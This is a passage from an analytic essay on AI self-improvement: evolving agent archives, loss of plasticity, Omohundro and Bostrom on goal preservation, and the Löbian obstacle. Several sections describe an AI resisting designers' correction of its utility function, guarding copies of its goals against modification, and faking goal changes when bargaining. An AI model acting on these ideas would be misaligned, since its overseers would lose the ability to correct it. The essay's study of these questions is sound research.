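The Darwin Gödel Machine creates a line of descendants rather than improving its original agent, which stays in the archive unchanged. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a later design, explicitly uses the language of breeding, recording each agent's source code as its genotype and its test results as its phenotype. It compares how several agents behaved on the same task to guide the next edit.

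Zhang and colleagues also tested a version closer to self-improvement in place, which kept only its latest working form and always modified that. It did worse, because after one bad change every later improvement was harder to make. With the archive, the system could go back to an earlier agent or continue from one whose performance had temporarily dropped. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two such drops, so a system that accepted only immediate gains would have abandoned it.

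Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, found the same pattern with a more flexible system. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In the new version, the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes are in one program, and the agent can edit all of it. The researchers tested it on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives the median test score over five runs.

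| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Each new agent replaces the last, with no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| The part that makes changes stays fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so that score exaggerates the gain. Results also varied widely between runs. But the full system did significantly better than both restricted versions on both jobs. Its agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way of tracking their own performance. When the researchers moved these agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the agents were much better than the starting agent at producing improved versions. They had therefore become better at improving agents in general. But the language model, the tests and the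 method of selecting parents stayed fixed, and the researchers do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

These comparisons count less against a careful AI than against one that overwrites itself and keeps no record. A dominant AI could keep backups, try each change on a copy and adopt only the best result, which would give it many of the advantages of an archive. This doesn't settle whether the resulting AI would still be the same agent.

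It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better code. Each round of rewriting involves more attempts at the test problems, and extra attempts alone raise the score. Wang and colleagues therefore compared a method that rewrites the harness with one that simply tries five times, giving both the same budget. With tests available to guide both, rewriting solved 69.7% of the command-line tasks and repeated attempts solved 82.0%. Without the tests, rewriting lowered the score of GPT-5.4, the model with the best starting score, from 75.3% to 69.7%. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), which separates the sources of such gains, likewise found that extra computation or overfitting to the test problems explained much of the improvement in many settings.

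The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly open to this criticism, since making several attempts was one of the features it developed. But overfitting cannot explain all of its gains, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. Wang and colleagues also found that rewriting was worthwhile in long, unfamiliar games that give detailed feedback, where adapting the harness to each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on one set of games and 11% on another.

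Self-rewriting can also make a system worse. An earlier program, STOP, improves other programs and then applies itself to its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), STOP's average performance rose from round to round when it used GPT-4 but fell when it used weaker models. Some of the newest systems depend even more on the model's judgement. ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), builds its next version by reasoning about source code, without testing candidates on tasks. This saves computation, but the drop in GPT-5.4's score shows that even a strong model can lower its own performance when it revises its harness with no outside check.

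### Moving to a new architecture

An AI could also design a new network with a different architecture, or arrangement of parts, and move its goals and knowledge there. The new network could be larger or work on a different principle, so the old one's limits would no longer apply. Only the AI's final goals must stay the same.

This is also the approach with the least evidence. Neither SEAL nor the Darwin Gödel Machine attempts it. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new language model, but left this to future work because of the cost and complexity. The AI would also have to find its goals in the old network and reproduce them in one that works differently, which would be hard if Assadi is right that values are not stored in a separate file.

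Even a perfect transfer would look a lot like building a successor. The old AI could keep running after the move, which would leave two separate systems, with the new one more capable. Switching off the old one at the moment of transfer would avoid the overlap but not change how the new one was created.

### Whether an old network can keep learning

An AI that wanted to avoid such a move could keep training the network it already had, though this may get harder over time. Engineers usually train a network and then freeze its weights while people use it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied networks that kept training as their tasks changed. Under standard training methods, the networks gradually lost *plasticity*, the ability to learn something new, until they learned no better than a network with far fewer layers.

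One of their experiments turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to learn to tell two kinds of object apart. In a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. This loss of plasticity, in which a network can no longer learn new skills properly, differs from the forgetting seen in SEAL, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

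Dohare and colleagues preserved networks' plasticity throughout their experiments by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units, the network's artificial neurons, to random values during training. An AI might therefore avoid this kind of ageing if it kept renewing parts of itself, although it would need to know that a rarely used unit had no bearing on its goals. The experiments used networks far smaller than today's language models, so they don't show that the remedy would work forever in a dominant AI. The remedy also wouldn't remove the limit that comes from a network's size, because resetting units doesn't add new ones.

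### Hanson on rot

Robin Hanson thinks the problem goes well beyond neural networks. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that most complex systems decay as they adapt. A car lasts as long as someone is willing to replace its worn parts, since each comes out separately. Firms, legal systems and large programs are harder to separate into parts, because every adaptation connects those parts in new ways. Programmers call the result *rot*. On a software company's podcast in 2025, Hanson said that large modified systems gradually become harder to change usefully, "and we throw them away" (quoted in Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*).

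He applies this to minds as well. In *The Age of Em* he guessed that copies made from new scans of young people would eventually have to replace worn-out ems. He also doubts that a superintelligence could improve itself indefinitely, preserve its values and rule the universe for ever, and he thinks people who expect this have not thought enough about rot. If he is right, a dominant AI might hold power for a long time but would eventually do better to start again than to keep patching itself. He makes a similar point about system designs in his Overcoming Bias post *Entrenchit Happens*. Once a system has grown large, anyone who wants a sufficiently different approach mostly has to start from scratch.

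In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees with Hanson. He argues that old software usually fails because people have stopped updating it and it no longer fits the systems around it, so continual change keeps it working. Hanson quotes objections to his view in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Software Rot?*, including the claims that repeated updates can make software more flexible and that programmers start afresh partly because writing code is more fun than reading it.

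Hanson's claim is mainly about how much work it takes to prevent decay. He accepts that programmers have sometimes halted it by reorganising their code, but says this mostly happens in small, simple systems with stable surroundings, or after an enormous amount of work. AI may greatly reduce the human effort required. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. An AI with many copies and cheap labour might therefore maintain its harness long after a human company would have given up. The fixes are weaker evidence that an AI could maintain its weights, since nobody can yet reorganise a neural network the way programmers reorganise code.

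Hanson gives one clear exception to the rule that adaptive systems rot. Generalist species, which can live in many environments, have kept adapting for very long periods, but their members still age and die. If this is the best available model for lasting adaptability, it favours a line of descendants over one organism that repairs itself.

### How AI progress happens now

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that self-transforming agents have no natural role in recursive improvement. He saw AI research as a collection of tasks, such as designing networks, preparing data and running tests, which specialised AI systems would gradually take over. These systems would help produce better AI technology, which would in turn produce better systems for doing the research. Progress could become very fast without any agent rewriting itself. The system that did the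 research could just as well improve a different system, and developers could test that system before relying on it.

Anthropic's account of its own work mostly fits this description. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These are the company's own measurements, and Anthropic warns that the test results do not translate directly into faster training of real models.

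People still choose the goals. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

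All this work goes into later models. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI autonomously designing and developing "its own successor", which is almost the opposite of an AI improving without being superseded. Anthropic also writes that Claude might one day continuously improve future versions of Claude. Claude is a series of models, so this would mean one model improving later ones, though the shared name makes it sound like one system improving itself.

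Most measured progress has come from replacing one model with another. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Successive models also raised SWE-bench scores from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A better harness can make a given model much more capable, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed, but that system started from what its model could already do.

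The leading AI model changes often. Epoch AI ranks models by an index that combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Some overtook others by margins too small to be statistically meaningful, so the leads would be somewhat longer if Epoch counted only clear differences. The index also doesn't show whether a company trained its new model from scratch or trained an older one further, which would be closer to self-improvement in place.

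This record is evidence against assuming that today's leading model will stay ahead, but it is weaker evidence about a dominant AI. Developers decide whether to replace today's models, and they lose nothing they care about when a better model takes over. Drexler's argument is also limited, because it concerns the most efficient way to make progress, and an AI that feared a successor might not share its goals could accept slower progress to keep control. Even now, being replaced doesn't always mean losing the lead to a rival. Of the six longest leads that Epoch lists, five belonged to OpenAI models, and one of these, o1, took the lead from OpenAI's own o1-mini. A company can stay ahead by replacing its models, and an AI could do the same if it could build successors that kept its goals.

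## Why an agent would keep its goals, and how it could store them

Whether a dominant AI upgrades itself or builds successors, it needs a reason to keep its goals and a way to preserve them for what may be a very long time.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that it would have the reason. He predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their *utility functions*, the scores by which they rank possible outcomes, from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, puts the argument for goal-content integrity in two sentences, which contain these steps:

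1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. Whether the world meets that goal depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. The agent will act later on whatever final goals it has by then.
4. If it has a different goal by then, it will probably do less for the present one.
5. It must decide now whether to allow the change, and it decides by its present goal.
6. So it has a reason to prevent the change.

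People tend to miss step 5 when they imagine that a cleverer AI would notice how pointless paperclips are and pick something better. A paperclip maximiser considering a love of stamps would judge the change only by paperclips, so a future full of stamps would score badly, however much its future self would enjoy it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on his paper, Omohundro gives the example of a malicious arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had cared about.

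Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. An agent will drop a subgoal whenever it learns of a better means, as a paperclip maximiser would close a factory that wasted steel. He also thinks that for software, keeping its goals is in a sense more basic than surviving, because an AI that can copy itself need not mind losing one copy if others continue the same work.

The argument assumes an agent that plans ahead and cares about more than its current task. A chess program that cared only about its current game would have no reason to care what goals its next version had. Even for an agent that plans ahead, the argument gives only one reason to keep its goals, and a large enough gain from changing them can outweigh it.

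### An offer of greater ability with a different goal

Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 100 tonnes of paperclips as it is, and values every tonne equally. Someone offers it an upgrade that would make it ten times as productive, but some versions of the upgrade would also change its goal.

| Offer | Expected paperclips (tonnes) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 100 | |
| Upgrade, same goal | 1,000 | Accept |
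| Upgrade, but it will want only stamps | 0 | Refuse |
| Upgrade, but it will spend 70% of its effort on stamps | 300 | Accept if nothing better is on offer |

If an upgrade multiplies the AI's output by *k*, and the upgraded AI would spend a share *s* of its effort on the old goal, the AI should accept when *k* × *s* is greater than 1. With a tenfold gain, it should accept any upgrade that leaves more than a tenth of its effort for paperclips. It would also have to consider later upgrades, because the upgraded AI will judge them by its new mixture of goals and might agree to give up paperclips altogether.

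The same formula applies to an upgrade that might damage the goal, if *s* is the chance that the goal survives. A weak AI that could become ten times as productive should take an upgrade with only a 20% chance of leaving its goal intact, since 10 × 0.2 = 2. A dominant AI has less to gain, so it has less reason to risk its goal. If it already expects to turn 95% of everything within its reach into paperclips, an upgrade can add at most the other 5%, so it should refuse any upgrade with more than a 5% chance of destroying the goal.

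### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its own final goals.

*Social signalling* matters when others can see an agent's goals. Potential partners may refuse a deal because they don't trust the agent to keep its side. The agent could then make honouring its commitments a final goal and let them verify that it has this goal.

*Social preferences* are other agents' wishes about what the agent's goals should be. The agent may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those wishes.

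An agent can also have *preferences about its own goals*, such as a final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Omohundro gives a more extreme example of a system whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero. The system does best by overwriting that function with zero, though he doubts anyone would want to design such a system.

Finally, an agent may delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store or process and will almost certainly never affect a decision. This seems the mildest of the four, since the agent expects to lose almost nothing.

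The two social exceptions apply only when other agents' opinions matter, so they should become less relevant as an AI becomes dominant. The other two could also apply to a singleton.

People change their goals more readily than the argument would suggest. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't care much about children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that the person may already value becoming someone who loves a child, or may value the experience and social role of being a parent, which also change the person's goals. He also suggests that people let their values drift because they often don't know exactly what those values are. Omohundro expects AIs to avoid this last problem by working out what their goals are and writing them down explicitly, so that future versions know what to pursue.

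### A formal version of the argument

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and finds that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. In the paper's model, each action both does something in the world and selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that wants to stay as it is chooses its current policy or utility function again.

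The three agents differ in how they evaluate the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores future events by the utility function it will have at the time.
- An *ignorant* agent scores them by its present utility function, but predicts its own behaviour as if modifying itself would not affect what it does.
- A *realistic* agent scores them by its present utility function and predicts correctly how its modified self would behave.

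Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function by typing a command, so that every situation scores the maximum of 1. As an illustration, suppose it plays one game per step, wins 60% of them, and values each game at 0.9 times the one before. A score of 1 in every game is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and winning 60% of the games is worth 6. Suppose also that after the change it would play carelessly and win no games.

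| Agent | Value of leaving its goal alone | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal so that its future self will be satisfied with anything. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving a meaningless score. The ignorant agent neither seeks nor avoids change, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent reasons as Omohundro and Bostrom expect.

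Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. If the agent switched to a policy that would act worse after some observation it might actually make, its expected utility would fall, so an optimal agent doesn't switch. Its next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, as long as its choices remain equally good. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

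The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, which a real AI would struggle to find out. It also assumes that the agent chooses optimally from the start, but a dominant AI improves itself because it doesn't yet choose optimally. The theorem therefore describes an ideal reasoner's incentive and doesn't establish what would happen to an AI that is still learning to reason.

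The theorem also assumes that the agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes. This rules out Bostrom's social exceptions, because a trading partner who could read the agent's goals would react to a change in them. The proof covers only changes to the utility function, so the chess player might still hack the program that reports its wins. Omohundro thought an AI could avoid that temptation if its goal referred to winning games in the world rather than to the number in its win counter.

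Everitt and colleagues also mention two problems with goal preservation. A realistic agent resists its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they built it to learn its values gradually, it may change itself so that it stops learning them. A dominant AI will therefore try to keep whatever goal it has when it becomes able to protect its goals, even a botched one.

### Storing a goal for a million years

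An agent that wants to keep its goal could still lose it to faulty hardware. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, calls the utility function the "most precious part" of a system. Rational systems would keep many copies of their data with error detection, spread the copies out because most damage is local, and defend them against intruders and manipulation.

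Keeping several copies of its goals can make an AI much less likely to lose them. Suppose it keeps three copies, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others. Once a year, the AI compares the copies and repairs any that differs from the majority. It loses its goals only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must fail, and the probability drops to about 0.001%.

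| Copies | Chance of losing the goal in 1 year | In 1,000 years | In 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | Almost certain |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.00004% | 0.04% |

Even a small company today can easily afford to store eleven copies of a file. Repairing the copies matters as much as having them. Without repairs, each copy would more likely than not be corrupt after 69 years, and from then on a majority vote would do worse than picking one copy at random. If every copy also carries a reliable check that reveals corruption, a single intact copy is enough to recover the file. With three such copies, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is one in a million.

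These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If a software fault has a one in 10,000 chance each year of ruining every copy at once, adding copies can't reduce the yearly risk below that, and over 1,000 years the risk adds up to almost 10%. An AI could store copies in different formats, on different machines and eventually on different planets, so that few natural events could destroy them all. Enemies would still be a threat. The archive's safety would also depend on the AI continuing to want to keep it, because a system with access to all the copies can overwrite them.

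### Keeping the meaning of a goal

A perfect copy of a text doesn't settle what the text means. A file containing the goal "make paperclips" may not specify whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or exists only in a simulation. Similarly, judges can read every word of an old constitution and still disagree about how it applies to something its drafters never imagined.

A digital agent could archive its written goals together with a complete working copy of itself to interpret them. Human institutions can't do this, because their founders die. Whenever a hard case arose, the agent could start the copy, ask for its judgement, and then return it to its original state so that the consultation didn't change it. It could also put the same question to several archived versions, or describe the case in different ways, and check whether the answers agreed. If they didn't, it could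 avoid the situation and accept a slightly worse outcome.

This also partly answers Assadi's point that values aren't stored in a separate file. An AI with a separate utility function could protect that function alone and keep learning. If its goals are spread through the same network as its knowledge, new experience may shift them, and copying the latest network will preserve the shifted goals. But the AI could freeze one copy as a reference while another keeps learning, and compare their decisions on a fixed set of cases. If the learning copy drifted, the AI could restore an earlier version.

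Restoring an earlier version throws away whatever the AI has learned since, unless it can separate that knowledge from the drift in its goals. An AI that did this often would stop growing, and growth is the reply's first requirement. The archived version is also less capable than its successor and relies on it for a description of the case, so a successor whose goals had drifted could choose which questions to ask or slant the description. Storage therefore works best against gradual, accidental change that the AI notices while it still objects to it. Whether the AI would notice is a separate problem, which includes the difficulty of proving anything about a more capable version of itself.

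### Goals that no longer fit the world

An agent can also keep its goal, interpret it sincerely, and then discover that the world doesn't contain what the goal refers to. Researchers call this an *ontological crisis* (an ontology is an agent's picture of what kinds of things exist). Bostrom, citing a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, notes that an agent that changes its ontology may also have to translate its old representation of the goal into the new ontology.

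For example, suppose people think weight is a property of an object alone, and build an AI to accumulate the greatest possible weight of gold. The AI later learns that weight also depends on gravity. It could then interpret its goal as maximising the gold's mass, and mine asteroids for more, or as maximising the force with which the gold presses down, and move it to a planet with stronger gravity. On Earth the two interpretations agree almost perfectly, so nothing in the AI's past behaviour shows which one is right.

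More copies of the original goal would not help here, because every copy contains the outdated concept. The AI could explain the new physics to an archived version of itself and ask what that version wants, but the answer might depend on how the AI explained it, and perhaps no single answer is the faithful one.

Still, an ontological crisis need not destroy an agent's goal. Any new theory of physics has to account for the objects people already handle, so a goal about paperclips should survive a revolution in physics better than a goal defined in terms of the old theory. The agent also has a reason to translate its goal carefully, since it wants to get it right. The danger is greater for goals that involve ideas such as a person, a mind or well-being, because a new theory might split one concept into several. Whether an AI had kept such a goal through its upgrades might then depend on how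 the goal was interpreted.

### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom's signalling exception is more important than its place in a list suggests, because it applies to any AI that has to deal with others on the way to dominance. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a version that applies to conflicts. An agent could make rivals hesitate to harm it by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even revenge that would do it more harm than good, and showing them that it has done so.

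Blackmail could also give an AI a reason to change its goals. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 50 tonnes of an AI's paperclips unless it hands over 10. An AI that cares only about paperclips will hand them over. But if it first gives itself an overwhelming hatred of giving in to blackmailers, and can prove this, most blackmailers won't bother. If a fraction *q* of them carry out the threat anyway, the AI can expect to lose 50*q* tonnes instead of 10, so the change is worthwhile if *q* is below 0.2. In a competitive world, many AIs might change themselves for similar reasons, and end up with goals shaped more by bargaining than by their designers.

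A change like this lasts. An AI that sincerely comes to value keeping its promises while it is weak cannot drop that value once it is strong, because it would judge the decision by its current goals, which include keeping promises. Goal-content integrity would protect the new goal as firmly as it had protected the old one. If humans could read an AI's goals while it still needed their cooperation, they might get a promise that it would keep honouring as a singleton. That promise would protect them even if the AI never became obsolete.

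Bargaining probably wouldn't often require an AI to change its final goals. It might instead make itself trustworthy by handing over collateral or giving its partner control of something the AI needs. It might also fake the change, if nobody could really read its goals. Bostrom considers an agent that follows *evidential decision theory*, under which it should prefer whatever action would be the best news about the world. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because this would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere had done the same. But he writes that it could get the same benefit by acting each time as if it had the altruistic goal.

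These cases matter to the reply from self-improvement mainly before an AI becomes dominant. They give an AI that is still gaining power much more reason to let its goals change than they give a singleton, which has nobody to reassure or deter.

### Goertzel's alternative to fixed goals

Ben Goertzel, who has long tried to build human-level AI, thinks permanently fixed goals are too narrow an aim. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he starts from the idea that open-ended intelligences both maintain themselves and grow into forms their earlier versions could not have understood. He considers two targets for such a system: *goal stability*, where its top-level goals settle and then stay roughly the same, and *moderated goal evolution*, where they may keep changing, but only at a modest pace.

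He doesn't expect designers to achieve either by making part of the system unchangeable. The adaptable parts would often get around the fixed part, and a capable AI could persuade or bribe someone to alter it. Setting AIs to guard one another only helps if the guards have suitable motives. He would instead give the system a *metagoal*, a goal about how its goals should change, and integrate it with the system's picture of itself and the rest of its thinking.

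For goal stability, Goertzel uses a theorem about *contraction mappings*. A contraction mapping shrinks the distance between any two points to at most a fraction *c* of what it was, where *c* is less than 1. Applying it repeatedly leads to a single *fixed point*, which the mapping does not move. He treats a period of self-modification as such a mapping, applied to the probabilities of the system's possible states. Suppose *c* is one half and the first round of changes moves the system 8 units on some scale. The next rounds move it at most 4, then 2, then 1, and it never ends up more than 16 units from where it began.

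Moderated evolution need not have such a limit. If the metagoal allows 1 unit of change per round, the system could be 100 units from where it started after 100 rounds, although no single round looked alarming. In Goertzel's most flexible versions, the metagoal also changes gradually, and so does the measure of what counts as gradual. He also suggests a hybrid, in which the system lets its goals evolve when this seems manageable and keeps them stable when too much is uncertain.

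Goertzel presents his mathematics as a sketch without full proofs, and does not expect absolute guarantees. Even a complete proof of stability would not be enough to support the reply, because a contraction mapping has only one fixed point, whatever the starting point. If the same mapping governed an AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted stamps, both would settle on the same goals, so at least one would have lost its original goals.

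By Bostrom's argument, an AI with a fixed final goal would have no reason to adopt the metagoal, which would let that goal change, so its designers would have to build the metagoal in from the start. If they did, the AI would expect its later versions to want something else, so it would again have some use for a rule protecting whoever is superseded.

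## Whether an AI can check that its improved self keeps its goals

A stored copy of its goal is useful to an AI only if the AI can tell whether a planned upgrade would still pursue that goal. This should be easiest for an AI whose code states its goal as an explicit utility function, because it could try to prove mathematically that the new version would serve the goal at least as well as the current one. Trained networks have no explicit utility function in their code, so their developers rely on tests, and an AI built this way would probably have to do the same.

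### Gödel machines

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) worked out how the first kind of AI could operate. His machine starts with an ordinary program for interacting with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs rest on *axioms*, statements taken as given, which describe the machine's hardware, its starting code, known facts about its environment, and its utility function. The proof searcher generates possible replacements for the machine's code and, for each one, looks for a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility than keeping the present code. If it finds a proof, the machine switches. The new code can replace even the proof searcher. The machine compares the two options using its present utility function, as Bostrom's agent does.

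The machine can't get stuck with a mediocre rewrite by taking the first one it finds. Keeping the present code includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so a proof that switching is better than keeping the code also shows that switching is better than waiting. The proof must also take into account the later rewrites that the first one would lead to. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch the machine makes is the best available to it, given its axioms and assuming that no contradiction follows from them.

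Some proofs would be easy, because the machine only has to work out which option would bring more utility, not how much each would bring. It might quickly prove, for example, that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the time the change takes. But it must ignore any improvement that it can't prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he argues, humans can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful.

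His assumption that the axioms are consistent causes more trouble, because the machine can't prove that either.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it creates a new version that reasons as it does, which creates another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. The following derivation is simplified from Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014).

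Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, meaning at least as good for its goal as some default action. It writes its proofs in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It is considering an upgrade to a more capable version of itself that will follow the same rule.

The agent can't examine the new version's future actions one by one. If it could predict them in detail, it would already be as capable as the new version. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Vingean principle* in a second report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report* (2015). So the agent needs a general argument:

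1. The new version will act only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. So whatever it does, *T* proves that the action is safe.
3. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. So whatever the new version does will be safe.

Step 3 looks harmless, since the agent already relies on *T* for everything it does. But the agent has to prove step 3 within *T*, and a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 prevents this. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves the sentence "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* already proves *P*. This follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

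1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".
2. Make a new system by adding to *T* the assumption that *P* is false. The new system can then prove that *T* does not prove *P*, because otherwise *P* would be true.
3. If *T* does not prove *P*, the new system is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "*P* is false" would amount to proving *P*.
4. So the new system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent.
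5. So the assumption that *P* is false leads to a contradiction, which means that *T* proves *P*.

Now let *P* be "this action is safe". *T* can prove step 3 only for actions it already proves safe, but the agent wanted an assurance about actions it hasn't examined. If a designer built *T* to prove that all its own proofs are correct, *T* would prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

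An agent can still justify trusting a weaker system than its own. Let *T*₀ be ordinary set theory, and make *T*₁ by adding the axiom that everything *T*₀ proves is true. Löb's theorem allows this, because the axiom covers *T*₀'s proofs and not *T*₁'s own. *T*₂ adds the same kind of axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₇ can then approve a version that reasons in *T*₆, which can approve one that reasons in *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent has reached *T*₀ and can't justify any more in this way. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the AI.

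An agent could start at *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead. If it rewrote itself once a year, it would have enough systems for a million years. But Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as another choice about what the agent will be next. An agent that needed this argument every time it relied on its future self could use up a million systems very quickly.

A Gödel machine has a further difficulty, because it has to prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is. It can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it could "prove" anything, so even without the rewrite it might by luck adopt the best possible plan. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite would do strictly better, and it never switches.

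The derivation applies whether an AI modifies its own program or builds a separate machine from scratch, so it faces the same obstacle either way. Fallenstein and Soares chose their model partly so that an agent could use the same tools to assess minor edits and radical changes of architecture. An AI that modifies itself may still have less to check in practice if most of its code stays the same.

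### Ways round the obstacle

Benja Fallenstein found a sequence of systems that ascends rather than descends. Each system proves only true statements and can prove that the next one is reliable for statements of a certain form, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. These statements claim that something checkable holds at every moment. An example is "Up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world", asserted for every *t*. Fallenstein and Soares show that claims about expected utility can also have this form, if the agent can compute the quantities involved and discounts the future enough for the total to be finite. A paperclip maximiser that cared equally about paperclips at all dates, for ever, would not meet the discounting condition.

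A system that vouched for more would risk what Yudkowsky named the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so it concludes that it can wait. Its next self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory escapes the paradox because it can't vouch for its next self, and so it presses the button now. A good solution must let an agent trust a sensible rewrite without letting it put things off for ever.

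According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the strongest repairs tried so far lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, says that the known solutions handle the example problems but are "by no means satisfactory", and that their success on the examples makes it harder to see what is wrong with them.

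Another approach is to use probabilities in place of proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed such a system in 2013, but Fallenstein later showed that it fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) had more success with *Logical Induction*, which describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The reasoner sets these probabilities like prices in a market where simple programs bet on the statements, so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

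Such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. If it learns that its later self will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives that statement a probability of roughly 90% or more now. It also becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length will derive a contradiction from its axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the reasoner never claims that its later judgements are guaranteed to be true.

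These results hold in the long run, and the method is far too slow to use. They also concern beliefs, and an AI's later self could reason flawlessly about mathematics but have different goals.

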